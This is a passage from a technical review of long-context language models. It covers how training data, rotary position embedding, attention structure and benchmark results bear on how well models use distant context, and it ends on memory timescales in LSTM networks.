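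Newer models show the same pattern over greater distances. Scheibner and colleagues measured four models on web pages and found that loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. In the one they trained themselves, predictions from short contexts came close to their final quality early in training, while predictions from long contexts kept improving slowly. That model had at least a hundred times less training data than the other three, and its loss fell a little more slowly at long distances. Both findings fit the idea that a model's usable range grows with its training data, although less training also makes a model worse in other ways. On poetry, loss seemed to reach a real plateau, perhaps because poems contain less long-range structure or because the models had seen less poetry.

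Lufkin and colleagues found that more context kept helping large models up to 131,008 tokens of prose, far more than the few tens of tokens at which Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory.

*COBS* (2026) tested models with sparse attention, in which each token uses only selected blocks of the earlier text to save computation. On natural documents of 32,000 tokens, the best version's loss stayed level at distant positions, while the loss of weaker versions rose. The paper interprets the level loss as a sign that the model was using distant tokens. The level loss shows that the additional context did no harm, but the loss would have kept falling if the model were still gaining from it.

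Average loss can also stay nearly flat while a model gets better at using distant text, because so few tokens depend on it. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counted key tokens, much as Jia and colleagues did, in 10,000 government reports of up to 32,768 tokens each. Tokens that clearly depended on context beyond the nearest 4,096 tokens made up 1.42% of the total. The median report had 330 of them, and the range was 6 to 7,127. If training made the correct token 2.7 times as likely in each of those places and changed nothing else, average loss would fall by only about 0.014, which is easy to overlook on a graph.

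### Longer windows and limited data

If the usable range depends on the amount of data, a context window much longer than that range should be a waste, and it can even make predictions worse. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models with different context windows on between 200 million and 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of data had a best window length, beyond which predictions on new text got worse. This length increased with the amount of data.

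Their explanation divides the loss into two parts. The first is the loss of an ideal predictor, which falls as the context grows. The second is the trained model's additional loss, which rises because a longer context gives the model more to learn and more chances to mistake coincidences for patterns. More data reduces this additional loss, so the best context length increases. This agrees with the moving threshold of Cagnetta and colleagues, but the argument is different. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in TinyStories. Longer contexts improved predictions on new stories up to a point, but also widened the gap between performance on the training stories and on new ones.

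A shortage of long text may not be the only problem. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models on 10 billion tokens from books, each at least 65,536 tokens long. Loss on language tests improved as the training window grew to about 8,192 tokens and then worsened. Scores on question-answering tests peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens. The pattern held for models from 20 million to 750 million parameters. The researchers argue that a model that can look a fact up in the surrounding text is less likely to store it in its parameters, and then does worse when the text is missing.

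That is a drawback of long-context training, and it isn't clear that more long books would remove it. But the test questions were short and came with no supporting text, so the experiment measured what the models lost on short inputs. It did not measure whether a longer window had made them better at using distant context, which is the ability the data-limit hypothesis is about.

### Extending a model that already works

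All the models behind the formula were trained from scratch, whereas developers usually train a model on short sequences first and longer ones later. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) followed the usual practice with three-billion-parameter models in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. They trained each model on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, then extended it to as many as 128,000 by training it further on books. The extension used only 5% as many tokens as the first stage.

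That was enough for a standard transformer to benefit from the longer context. Its lead over two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, grew as the context got longer. Those designs had direct access to only the last 8,000 or so tokens and compressed everything earlier into a fixed-size memory, so the growing lead suggests that the transformer was getting useful information from text further back.

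Longer training still brings gains, but each one takes more data than the last. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through this second stage, testing it on 64,000-token samples of Chinese, English and code. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each token, fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Each doubling of the extra training therefore improved perplexity by about the same amount as the one before, but took twice as many additional tokens.

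The agent records in *daVinci-Agency* are a more extreme case. They total only about 20 million tokens, less than the largest training sets used to test the formula, yet training on them improved GLM-4.6 because the model could already read code, follow instructions and use tools. The formula estimates how much data a model needs to learn long-range patterns from scratch, so it could greatly overstate the amount needed by a model that already has most of the necessary skills.

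## Rare distances in transformer training

A transformer gets little practice with long distances, even from a text full of long-range connections. In any text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs of tokens are next to each other, but only one pair, the first and last tokens, is 2,047 tokens apart. If a transformer has to learn how to use each distance from practice, it will learn the longest ones worst.

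### How a transformer represents distance

At each token, attention computes a list of numbers called a query, and every earlier token has a list of the same size called a key. The model multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, then adds up the results to get a score for that earlier token. Tokens with higher scores contribute more to the computation. Without information about position, a given query and key would produce the same score however far apart their tokens were.

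Most current models supply that information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It groups the numbers in each list into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If an arrow turns by θ per token, a query's arrow at position *m* turns by *m*θ and a key's arrow at position *n* turns by *n*θ. The score depends on the angle between the two arrows, which the turns change by (*m* − *n*)θ, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. Different pairs turn at different speeds. In a common set-up, the fastest arrow turns by 57 degrees per token, and the slowest needs about 47,000 tokens for a full turn.

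Each distance therefore produces its own combination of angles, and a model gets used to that combination only by meeting it in training.

### How often each distance occurs

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted these meetings. A document of length |s| contains |s| − i pairs of tokens at distance i, or none if the document is too short. Over a whole collection, the frequency of distance i is

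f(i) = Σ max(|s| − i, 0), summed over all documents s.

A full sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,098,176 token pairs, including each token paired with itself. Pairs at least 1,024 tokens apart account for 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 of them, or 25%. Pairs at least 1,536 tokens apart account for 131,328, or about 6%.

Shorter documents lower these shares. Suppose a developer adds four documents of 512 tokens each. That doubles the amount of text, but all of the roughly 525,000 new pairs are less than 512 tokens apart, so the two shares fall to 20% and 5%. An and colleagues found similar shares, under 20% and under 5%, in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of 627 billion tokens, after cutting long documents into pieces of 2,048 tokens. Joining short documents end to end would return the shares to 25% and 6%, but many of the distant pairs would then link tokens from unrelated documents.

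### A test of whether frequency matters

An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a trillion tokens from SlimPajama. One had a context window of 2,048 tokens and the other 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers ("needles") in a long run of essays and asked the model for them at the end. A model passed if it found at least two. They lengthened the text by 128 tokens at a time, running 500 trials at each length, until the model failed. The longest input on which it passed was its effective context length.

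Both models reached an effective length of 1,024 tokens after about 300 billion tokens of training. The model with the larger window then reached 1,400 after 400 billion tokens, while the other took about a trillion. Distances up to about 1,024 occur similarly often in training with either window, but the counts differ increasingly beyond that. When the researchers plotted effective length against the number of times that distance had occurred in each model's training, the two curves lined up. For example, when each model's effective length reached 1,280, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training.

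This is the most direct evidence that rare distances hold transformers back, but it comes from only two models, and the researchers could not vary frequency on its own. A larger window also keeps longer documents whole, so the model with the 4,096-token window saw both more pairs and more real connections at a distance of 1,280. The curves alone can't show whether the other model had too little training on the angles or on long-range content.

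### Reusing familiar distances

An and colleagues propose a fix called STRING (shifted rotary position embedding), which relabels distances while the model runs, with no further training. Because it changes only the angles, it helps to separate these explanations.

In a window of nine tokens, the last token normally has the others at distances 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and itself at 0. STRING subtracts 3 from the labels of the six farthest tokens, which removes the rarest labels, 8, 7 and 6, and gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. A token three places back then has the same label as the last token itself. To keep nearby tokens distinct, STRING adds a small constant, usually 128 in a full-sized model, to every label it has changed. In Llama 3.1, with its window of 128,000 tokens, a token 100,000 places back gets the label for a distance of about 57,000.

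The researchers tried STRING on the needle test and on RULER and InfiniteBench, two collections of tests with long inputs.

| Test | Model | Standard score | Score with STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four needles | Average of seven open models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
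| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

These gains are large for a change that needs no training, but they are uneven. About 70% of the improvement on InfiniteBench came from one of its nine tasks, looking up a value by its key in a long list, where the score rose from 2.2 to 76.1. The score on questions about long English texts rose only from 13.7 to 16.7.

Another team has since reproduced the effect. In *LaMPE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reran STRING on Llama 3.1 8B with seven InfiniteBench tasks, and the average score rose from 54.8 to 60.7. Their own method, which uses a wider range of distance labels as the input gets longer, reached 62.9. They also found that predictions became substantially worse when the labels went beyond about three-quarters of the training window.

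STRING supports the weak form of the data-limit hypothesis but counts against a ceiling, at least for finding and using a fact. Rarity clearly hurt these models, which had long windows but could not use the far end of them properly. However, they had already learned the skill from shorter distances, and unfamiliar angles were preventing them from using it further back. They recovered the ability without any more long text. The result may depend on the skill, because finding a number is the same task at 5,000 tokens as at 50,000, while noticing that a supplier has slowly become less reliable may have no short version for a model to reuse.

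Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, went further and removed the distance labels. Models trained without RoPE from the start learn more slowly, so the researchers took models already trained with it, removed it, and briefly trained them further at their original window length. Information about token order was still available to the models because no token can attend to later ones. On texts longer than its 2,048-token window, the small model SmolLM's score for finding needles rose from 0 to 74.9. With YaRN, a common method that slows the rotations to fit longer texts, the score was 48.3.

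This extra training used no text longer than the models' original windows, so the result is stronger evidence than STRING that retrieval can extend to new distances. Scores improved less on harder tasks. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, SmolLM rose from 0.4 to 7.9 and the larger Llama 2 7B from 10.4 to 12.9.

Long inputs also cause difficulties that have nothing to do with rare distances. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list undertrained positions as one of three causes of short effective contexts. Another is crowding. Attention turns scores into shares that add up to one, so if one relevant token scores *m* points higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones, its share is

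e^m / (e^m + n).

To get half of the attention, the relevant token must score 6.9 points higher than each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens, or 11.5 points higher than each of 100,000. STRING doesn't change the number of irrelevant tokens, so its gains can't come from having fewer of them. Competition from those tokens may explain some of the errors that remain.

### Lost in the middle

If rare distances were the only problem, a model answering a question at the end of a text would have the most trouble with facts at the beginning. An and colleagues saw this in 13 open models, which failed most often when the number they had to find was in the first third of the text. But many other tests have found that models use information from the beginning and end of a text well and information from the middle badly. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern "lost in the middle". The frequency of distances can't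 explain it, because the beginning is further from the question than the middle.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, suggest that the pattern comes from a mixture of short-range and long-range demands in training. They borrowed two tasks from research on human memory and trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, while in running span it has to give only the last one to seven items. Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and tended to start from the beginning of the list, whereas those trained on running span favoured the end. When the researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 on both tasks together, recall of the full list became U-shaped.

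This shows that mixed demands can produce the effect, although ordinary text might produce it in some other way. Rarity explains less of the effect than it might seem to. In the combined task, the models had to recall the last few items more often, which explains why they remembered those items better. But they had to recall the first item exactly as often as the thirty-second, so the advantage of the beginning must have another source. A larger model, built like Llama 3.2 1B, recalled almost the whole list despite the mixed training, so a transformer trained this way can recall the middle too.

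The other source seems to be the way the network passes information along. In a simplified network with three tokens, each layer replaces every token with the average of itself and all the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. After two, it is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, because the second and third tokens already contained part of the first. More layers give the first token even more influence. Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information directly from layer to layer. These help the last token keep a strong influence on the output at its own position, but tokens in the middle benefit from neither effect.

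Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out this pattern mathematically and found it in a 24-layer network with random weights, before any training. It was almost identical with and without RoPE. A trained version of the same network still had the overall U-shape, along with sharp local peaks at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token affects the output, not how accurately a model retrieves it, and does not claim that training can't overcome the bias. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, developed a related theory and tested it on 30 combinations of model and dataset. The theory's predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of each token than those of two simpler theories.

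Training data still affect how much of this bias remains. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, also trace the advantage of early tokens to the network's structure, but in their small controlled experiments the U-shape appeared only with some kinds of training data that favoured particular positions. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) studied models that search engines use to match questions to passages. These models were least sensitive to where an answer was when their training data spread the answers evenly over positions, with little or no loss of average accuracy.

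### Rebalancing the data

Developers can make long distances less rare by adding long documents to the training data. Jia and colleagues gave two models 20 billion tokens of further training and tested them on RULER with inputs of 256,000 tokens. One version of each model trained only on short documents packed together. The other versions got about a third of their tokens from long documents, which the researchers chose either at random or with their filter for distant connections.

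| Training data | Qwen3-8B | OLMo 3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Short documents only | 67.4 | 43.7 |
| With random long documents | 73.1 | 53.1 |
| With selected long documents | 77.2 | 55.9 |

Long documents helped both models, and selected ones helped more. The difference was much smaller on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning about long documents. After some training on instructions, the three versions of Qwen3-8B scored 33.2, 33.9 and 35.0.

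Adding more of the longest examples does not always help. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) reports that making long documents almost as common as short ones made the model worse, although the researchers tried only one such mixture. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026), a natural spread of lengths did as well as or better than a mixture with more examples close to the 128,000-token maximum. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's RULER scores were within about one point of their final values after 30 billion tokens of long-context training, and the next 87 billion added very little. These results would be surprising if a shortage of maximum-length examples were the main obstacle.

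### Rebalancing the positions

Developers can also expose models to more long distances without changing the text. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, trained models on each text twice, once with its normal position labels and once with altered ones, and rewarded them for making the same predictions both times. In the "skip" version, they inserted a gap in the labels at a random point, so that the text before it seemed further from the text after it. In the "cyclic" version, they shifted all the labels along and wrapped the highest ones round to the start. They compared both with PoSE, an earlier method that trains directly on labels with gaps.

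All versions below started from Llama 3 8B and trained on four billion tokens from books. The scores are for inputs of 64,000 tokens.

| Training method | RULER average | A difficult lookup task | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3 | 31.0 | 70.4 |
| PoSE | 67.5 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| Skip | 69.3 | 82.6 | 43.9 |
| Cyclic | 71.3 | 88.4 | 67.1 |

Altering the labels while keeping the same books raised the average by 10 to 14 points. On the same lookup task, standard training left another model, Qwen3-4B, clearly less accurate in the middle of the text, and both new methods raised accuracy there.

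Variable tracking got worse with all three methods. In this task, a model has to follow a value as the text copies it from one variable to another. This is closer than lookup is to how an agent keeps track of a changing project. As with the documents Jia and colleagues selected, more practice with long distances mostly made models better at finding things. An agent also has to work out which of the earlier decisions it finds still apply.

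## What long-context benchmarks show

Researchers test how well a model handles a long input in four main ways. The model may have to find a planted fact, tell apart several nearly identical items, follow a chain of links, or answer a question that depends on the whole text. OpenAI's recent models have almost mastered telling apart similar items over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and finding a planted fact is easier still. Following a chain of links remains harder. None of these tests requires a model to carry out a long piece of work.

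### What the model has to do

The simplest tests hide a fact in unrelated text, as An and colleagues did with their six-digit numbers. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems, notes that recent models get nearly perfect scores on the standard version, finding one hidden sentence. That version is easy partly because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so the model can look for a match.

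*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tests whether models can find relevant text that shares little wording with the question. In one item, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The word "Dresden" never appears in the text, so the model has to find the sentence about Yuki and know that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score at that length, although all had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

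OpenAI's MRCR tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes the input as a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. For example, the user might ask for a poem about otters eight times, with many other requests in between, and then ask the model to repeat the third poem. Searching for "otters" turns up eight candidates, and a model that chose among them at random would be right 12.5% of the time. To identify the third poem, the model also has to keep track of the first two, so it can't ignore the early part of the conversation even when the answer comes late.

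GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the input with one-way links between labelled points, such as "K7 → Q2". In the "parents" version, the model lists every point that links to a given point. In the breadth-first version, it lists the points a certain number of steps from a starting point, such as every point exactly two steps from K7. The links it needs can be anywhere in the input, and it has to find the first links before it can identify the relevant second ones. The F1 score combines the share of correct points that the model finds with the share of its listed points that are correct.

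RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) has 13 tasks, including finding hidden facts and tracking variables. In one task, the model has to list the most common words in a long jumble, which requires using the whole text because no single passage contains the answer. LongBench v2 (Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses real documents instead, with 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to two million words. For some questions, the model is given a novel and has to identify the order in which several events took place.

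### Scores by input length

In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models that accepted inputs of at least 32,000 tokens. Only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length, judged against the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

MRCR shows the change since then most clearly. The table gives scores on the version with eight identical requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results for that model, released in autumn 2026, and for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older models' scores at a million tokens come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison published in March, and their scores at 256,000 tokens come from the website Aigazine.

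| Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% (256,000 tokens) | 24.5% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92–93% (256,000 tokens) | 76% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |

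On the longest inputs, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 36.6% to 96.3% within a year. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra alone, the gap to a perfect score shrank to a seventh of its size. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists a context window of a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, for Google's model, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same size for Anthropic's.

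*Long Context Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 had seemed almost unbeatable on this kind of test, scoring 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. But its window ended at 256,000 tokens, so it could not be tested on longer inputs. When OpenAI extended the window to a million tokens in GPT-5.4, the decline beyond 256,000 became visible. Later models removed most of it. The weak form of the data-limit hypothesis would predict that a new range works badly at first and improves with further development, though this pattern would also fit several other explanations.

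Scores on GraphWalks are lower. Agentpedia, a site for developers, gives these F1 scores from Anthropic's own tests of two models released earlier in 2026:

| Task and input length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Breadth-first, 1 million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5 found nearly all the links that pointed to a given point, but did much worse when it had to follow links onward. Part of this gap must come from compounding errors, because a model that misses a link at the first step also misses every point beyond it. The drop between 256,000 and a million tokens is harder to interpret, because a longer GraphWalks input is also a bigger graph, so the model has more work to do as well as more text to read. The scores are still high by recent standards. LLM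 Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists seven models tested beyond 128,000 tokens, with an average score of 35% on the breadth-first task.

Smaller open models are still some way behind. The best of those that Jia and colleagues trained reached 77.2 on RULER at 256,000 tokens.

*LongBench v2* was difficult for people as well. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and the best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 57.7%. The time limit makes this a weak comparison with human ability, since 15 minutes is too short to read a long novel. But these results help to interpret the scores of 33 to 35 that Jia and colleagues' versions of Qwen3-8B achieved, which were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

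Anthropic has moved away from tests of this kind for its newest models. The only long-context result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is from ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, a large video-processing system. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Some of Fable 5.1's attempts filled the whole million-token window.

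### Longer inputs with nothing extra to find

Models can do worse on longer inputs even when they can find all the relevant facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to mathematics, question-answering and coding problems, and looked at cases where the model could recite everything it needed word for word. Performance still fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input got longer, at lengths well within the models' context windows.

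They then tested which feature of the long input was responsible. Performance also fell when the added text was only blank space, which should distract a model very little. It fell when they blocked all attention to the added tokens, so crowding could not be the cause. It also fell when they put all the relevant material directly before the question, leaving almost no distance between the two.

Too little training on long distances could explain the result with blocked attention, where the evidence and the question were still far apart, but it can't easily explain the result where the evidence was next to the question. There may be more than one cause, and at least one seems to have little to do with how rarely the training data links distant tokens.

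Models can also lose accuracy on much shorter inputs. In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg padded short reasoning problems with irrelevant text. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% as the inputs grew to 3,000 tokens, or about four pages. Inputs of that length were common in the training of the models tested, so a shortage of long examples is a poor explanation for the decline.

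Chroma found a similar pattern in 18 models of the GPT-4.1 generation. In one test, models had to copy a text made of a single word repeated many times, with one slightly different word among the repeats. They became less reliable as the text got longer. Copying needs no search and hardly any reasoning, but the output grows with the input, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Chroma has a commercial interest in the result, because its software selects short passages so that models don't have to read long inputs.

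When Du and colleagues had GPT-4o first write out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that shorter text, its scores on RULER rose by up to 4%. An agent that keeps good notes might benefit in the same way.

These models are all older, and it isn't clear how much of the effect remains in models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR results can't show this, because MRCR measures whether a model finds the right text, not how well it reasons afterwards.

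### Relevant facts that lie far apart

Most hidden-fact tests vary how far a fact is from the question. An agent often has to combine several facts that are also far from one another. For example, an agent running a shop has to compare deliveries from January, April and August to tell whether a supplier is getting worse.

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this spacing on its own. Each item had ten relevant pieces of information in an input of about 32,000 tokens. The researchers kept the content and total length the same and increased the gaps between the pieces in 16 steps, from side by side to spread evenly over the whole input, about 3,600 tokens apart.

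The three tasks were finding entries in a large table, picking out the Wikipedia passages relevant to a question, and solving programming problems using a long manual. The three commercial models were tested on all three tasks, and the six open models only on the table search. On the programming problems, performance rose and fell by 20 to 30% as the spacing changed. On the other two tasks, it fell sharply with the first increases in spacing, then more slowly.

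The Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was badly "lost in the middle", and the 14-billion-parameter version was much less so. But versions with up to 72 billion parameters were still almost as sensitive to spacing as the smallest. Tian and colleagues say they can't explain either effect.

One possible explanation for the spacing effect is that models learn to look for the second fact near the first, because related facts usually appear close together in text. That habit would come from the training data, as the data-limit hypothesis supposes, but it would reflect how related facts cluster rather than a shortage of long documents. A gap of 3,600 tokens is also short compared with the context windows of the models tested. The sharp early fall fits this explanation better than it fits a gradual loss of skill as distances become rarer in the data.

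In the same experiments, two models did much worse at searching the table when the question came only at the end than when it came at the beginning or in both places. Because no token can attend to later ones, a model that sees the question last has to process the whole table without knowing what to look for. Agents partly share this problem because, although they usually receive their instructions at the start, they often discover much later that some detail was important. For example, when the shopkeeper's first delivery is two days late, there is no sign yet that this is the start of a trend.

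### Lengths that developers train for

The rise in MRCR scores is strong evidence against a fixed limit on how far back a transformer can retrieve information, at least up to a million tokens. Mohsin and colleagues listed short effective contexts among the "fundamental limits that scale cannot surmount". Their reasons may still apply to some tasks, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% makes such a limit unlikely on MRCR.

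High scores on long-context benchmarks are much weaker evidence that models can extend a skill to spans they have never trained on. A developer who sells a model with a million-token window has a strong incentive to train it on inputs of about that length. Training data for MRCR is especially easy to make, because a short program can generate any number of million-token conversations in which the user repeats a request, along with the correct answer to each question. Developers can therefore make long-range retrieval as common in training as they like, even though it is rare in books and web pages.

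OpenAI has not said what produced its gains. They could come from more long training data, changes to the network, or longer reasoning before each answer, since OpenAI publishes each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. The open experiments are more informative about causes. Jia and colleagues changed only the training documents, and RULER scores rose. Choosing documents for long-context training clearly helps, which supports the weak form of the hypothesis and shows that the scarcity is fairly easy to fix for retrieval.

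A proper test of extrapolation would take a model trained only on texts of up to, say, 100,000 tokens and give it inputs of a million. In the closest existing experiment, Gelberg and colleagues removed distance labels, which extended retrieval to new lengths but helped much less with combining facts. Outside researchers can't run a proper test on leading models because the companies don't publish the lengths they train on.

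Success on artificial conversations may not carry over to long projects, because long projects are harder to simulate and grade. No program can produce a realistic year of running a business, including customers who change their minds, and then mark each decision as right or wrong. The simulated shops come closest, but their markets are much simpler than real ones.

### From finding to acting

A million tokens is short for an agent, even though it would make a long document. A run of Vending-Bench uses about 25 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 25 times. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" on long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. This claim is about the model together with its notes, so a retrieval score for a single window can't confirm or refute it.

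ProgramBench is closer to sustained work, because the agent has to plan, write and correct a large amount of code. But the agent keeps the original program throughout, so if it forgets how the program handles an empty file, it can check by running the program again. It can also reread its own code on the disk. Forgetting therefore does little harm, whereas a manager who forgets a promise to a customer may get no reminder until the customer leaves. Anthropic reports a single average over short and long attempts, so the score of 87.6% could include a decline on the longest ones.

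A model can be very good at retrieval and still fail at many other agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores nearly perfectly on MRCR but completes 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult engineering and scientific jobs done at the command line. Many of its failures probably come from the difficulty of the work rather than its length, but better retrieval would be unlikely to fix them.

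OpenAI also describes a more direct failure of coherence. When a user sent a new instruction partway through a job, its earlier models sometimes treated it as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those models, poor retrieval is unlikely to be the reason, since it scored 91.5% at picking out one of eight identical requests from up to 512,000 tokens. In that case, it could probably have quoted the original request correctly if asked, but sometimes failed to keep following it without a reminder.

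## Memory timescales in recurrent and state-space models

A transformer can quote a request from 500,000 tokens ago because it stores separate information about every token in its context window. A recurrent model instead has a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each token and that must hold all its information about earlier text. This takes much less memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-billion-parameter design for comparison, in which a standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes to store 32,000 tokens of context. One of the paper's recurrent layers needs about one mebibyte, however long the text is.

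New text gradually displaces old text in the model's state. The model's memory timescale is how long information survives there, and it depends partly on the training data, as the data-limit hypothesis would suggest. But recurrent models also have trouble with long spans for reasons that more long-range data would not remove.

### Why each unit forgets exponentially

In an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was widely used before transformers, each unit of the state holds one number, *c*. At every token, the network multiplies this number by a forget gate *f*, between 0 and 1, and adds something new:

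c_t = f × c_(t−1) + new input.

With a gate of 0.99, 99% of the old content survives one step, 98% survives two, and 37% survives 100. The unit's timescale is the number of steps it takes to fall to 37%:

T = −1 / ln f.

A gate of 0.9 gives a timescale of about 10 steps, 0.99 about 100, and 0.999 about 1,000. Memory decays exponentially because every step removes the same fraction of what is left. After 1,000 steps, a unit with a gate of 0.99 retains about 0.004% of its original content.

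In practice the gate varies from token to token, so a unit can retain information for longer when its gate stays near 1. In *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated each unit's timescale from its average gate value over a set of test texts.

### From exponentials to a power law

The dependence between words in text falls with distance roughly as a power law, which in the long run is far slower than any exponential. A single unit can't match this because its memory decays exponentially, but a network can combine many units with different timescales. Mahto and colleagues worked out which mixture of timescales would give a power law.

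If P(T) describes how common each timescale T is, the average memory after *t* steps is

∫ P(T) e^(−t/T) dT.

They took P(T) to be an inverse gamma distribution with shape *d* and scale 1:

P(T) = T^(−d−1) e^(−1/T) / Γ(d),

where Γ(d) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The two exponentials then combine into e^(−(1+t)/T). Substituting u = (1 + t)/T and integrating gives an average memory of exactly

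(1 + t)^(−d).

With *d* = 0.5, the average memory falls to 10% of its initial value after 99 steps and 1% after 9,999. A single unit with a timescale of 100 retains more at first, 37% after 99 steps, but less than one part in 10^43 after 9,999.

The mixture needs only a few units with long memories. With *d* = 0.56, about 80% of the units have timescales below 20 tokens and about 2% above 1,000.

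### A language model with built-in timescales

When Mahto and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the timescales of its units roughly followed an inverse gamma distribution. More than 90% were below 10 tokens, and none was above 150. When they trained the same network on artificial text that preserved only how often each word follows another, the units clustered around a single, very short timescale. So a recurrent network's memory adapts to the range of the patterns in its data.

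Next they built the distribution into the network, which had three layers. Before training, they fixed the timescales of the 1,150 units in the middle layer using an inverse gamma distribution with shape 0.56. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank.

| How often the word occurs in the training text | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM with fixed timescales |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 times | 6.82 | 6.84 |
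| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 27.77 | 27.14 |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 184.19 | 176.11 |
| Fewer than 100 times | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 |

Common words such as "the" depend mostly on the words just before them, and the new timescales made no difference to their perplexity. Rare words depend more on the subject of the text, which may have been clear for several paragraphs, and their perplexity fell by about 7%. Switching off the units with timescales of 20 to 300 tokens hurt predictions of rare words most, while switching off those with the shortest timescales hurt predictions of common words most.

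The researchers also tested long-range memory directly, using strings made of two kinds of nested brackets. To predict which kind of bracket can close next, the network has to keep track of which kind is still open. Both versions got most strings right when matching brackets were at most 75 steps apart. At longer distances, the version with fixed timescales got 5 to 10% more strings right.

Overall perplexity improves only slightly, by less than 3%. But both networks had the same training data, so the ordinary one had missed patterns that its data contained.

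### Vanishing gradients and the curse of memory

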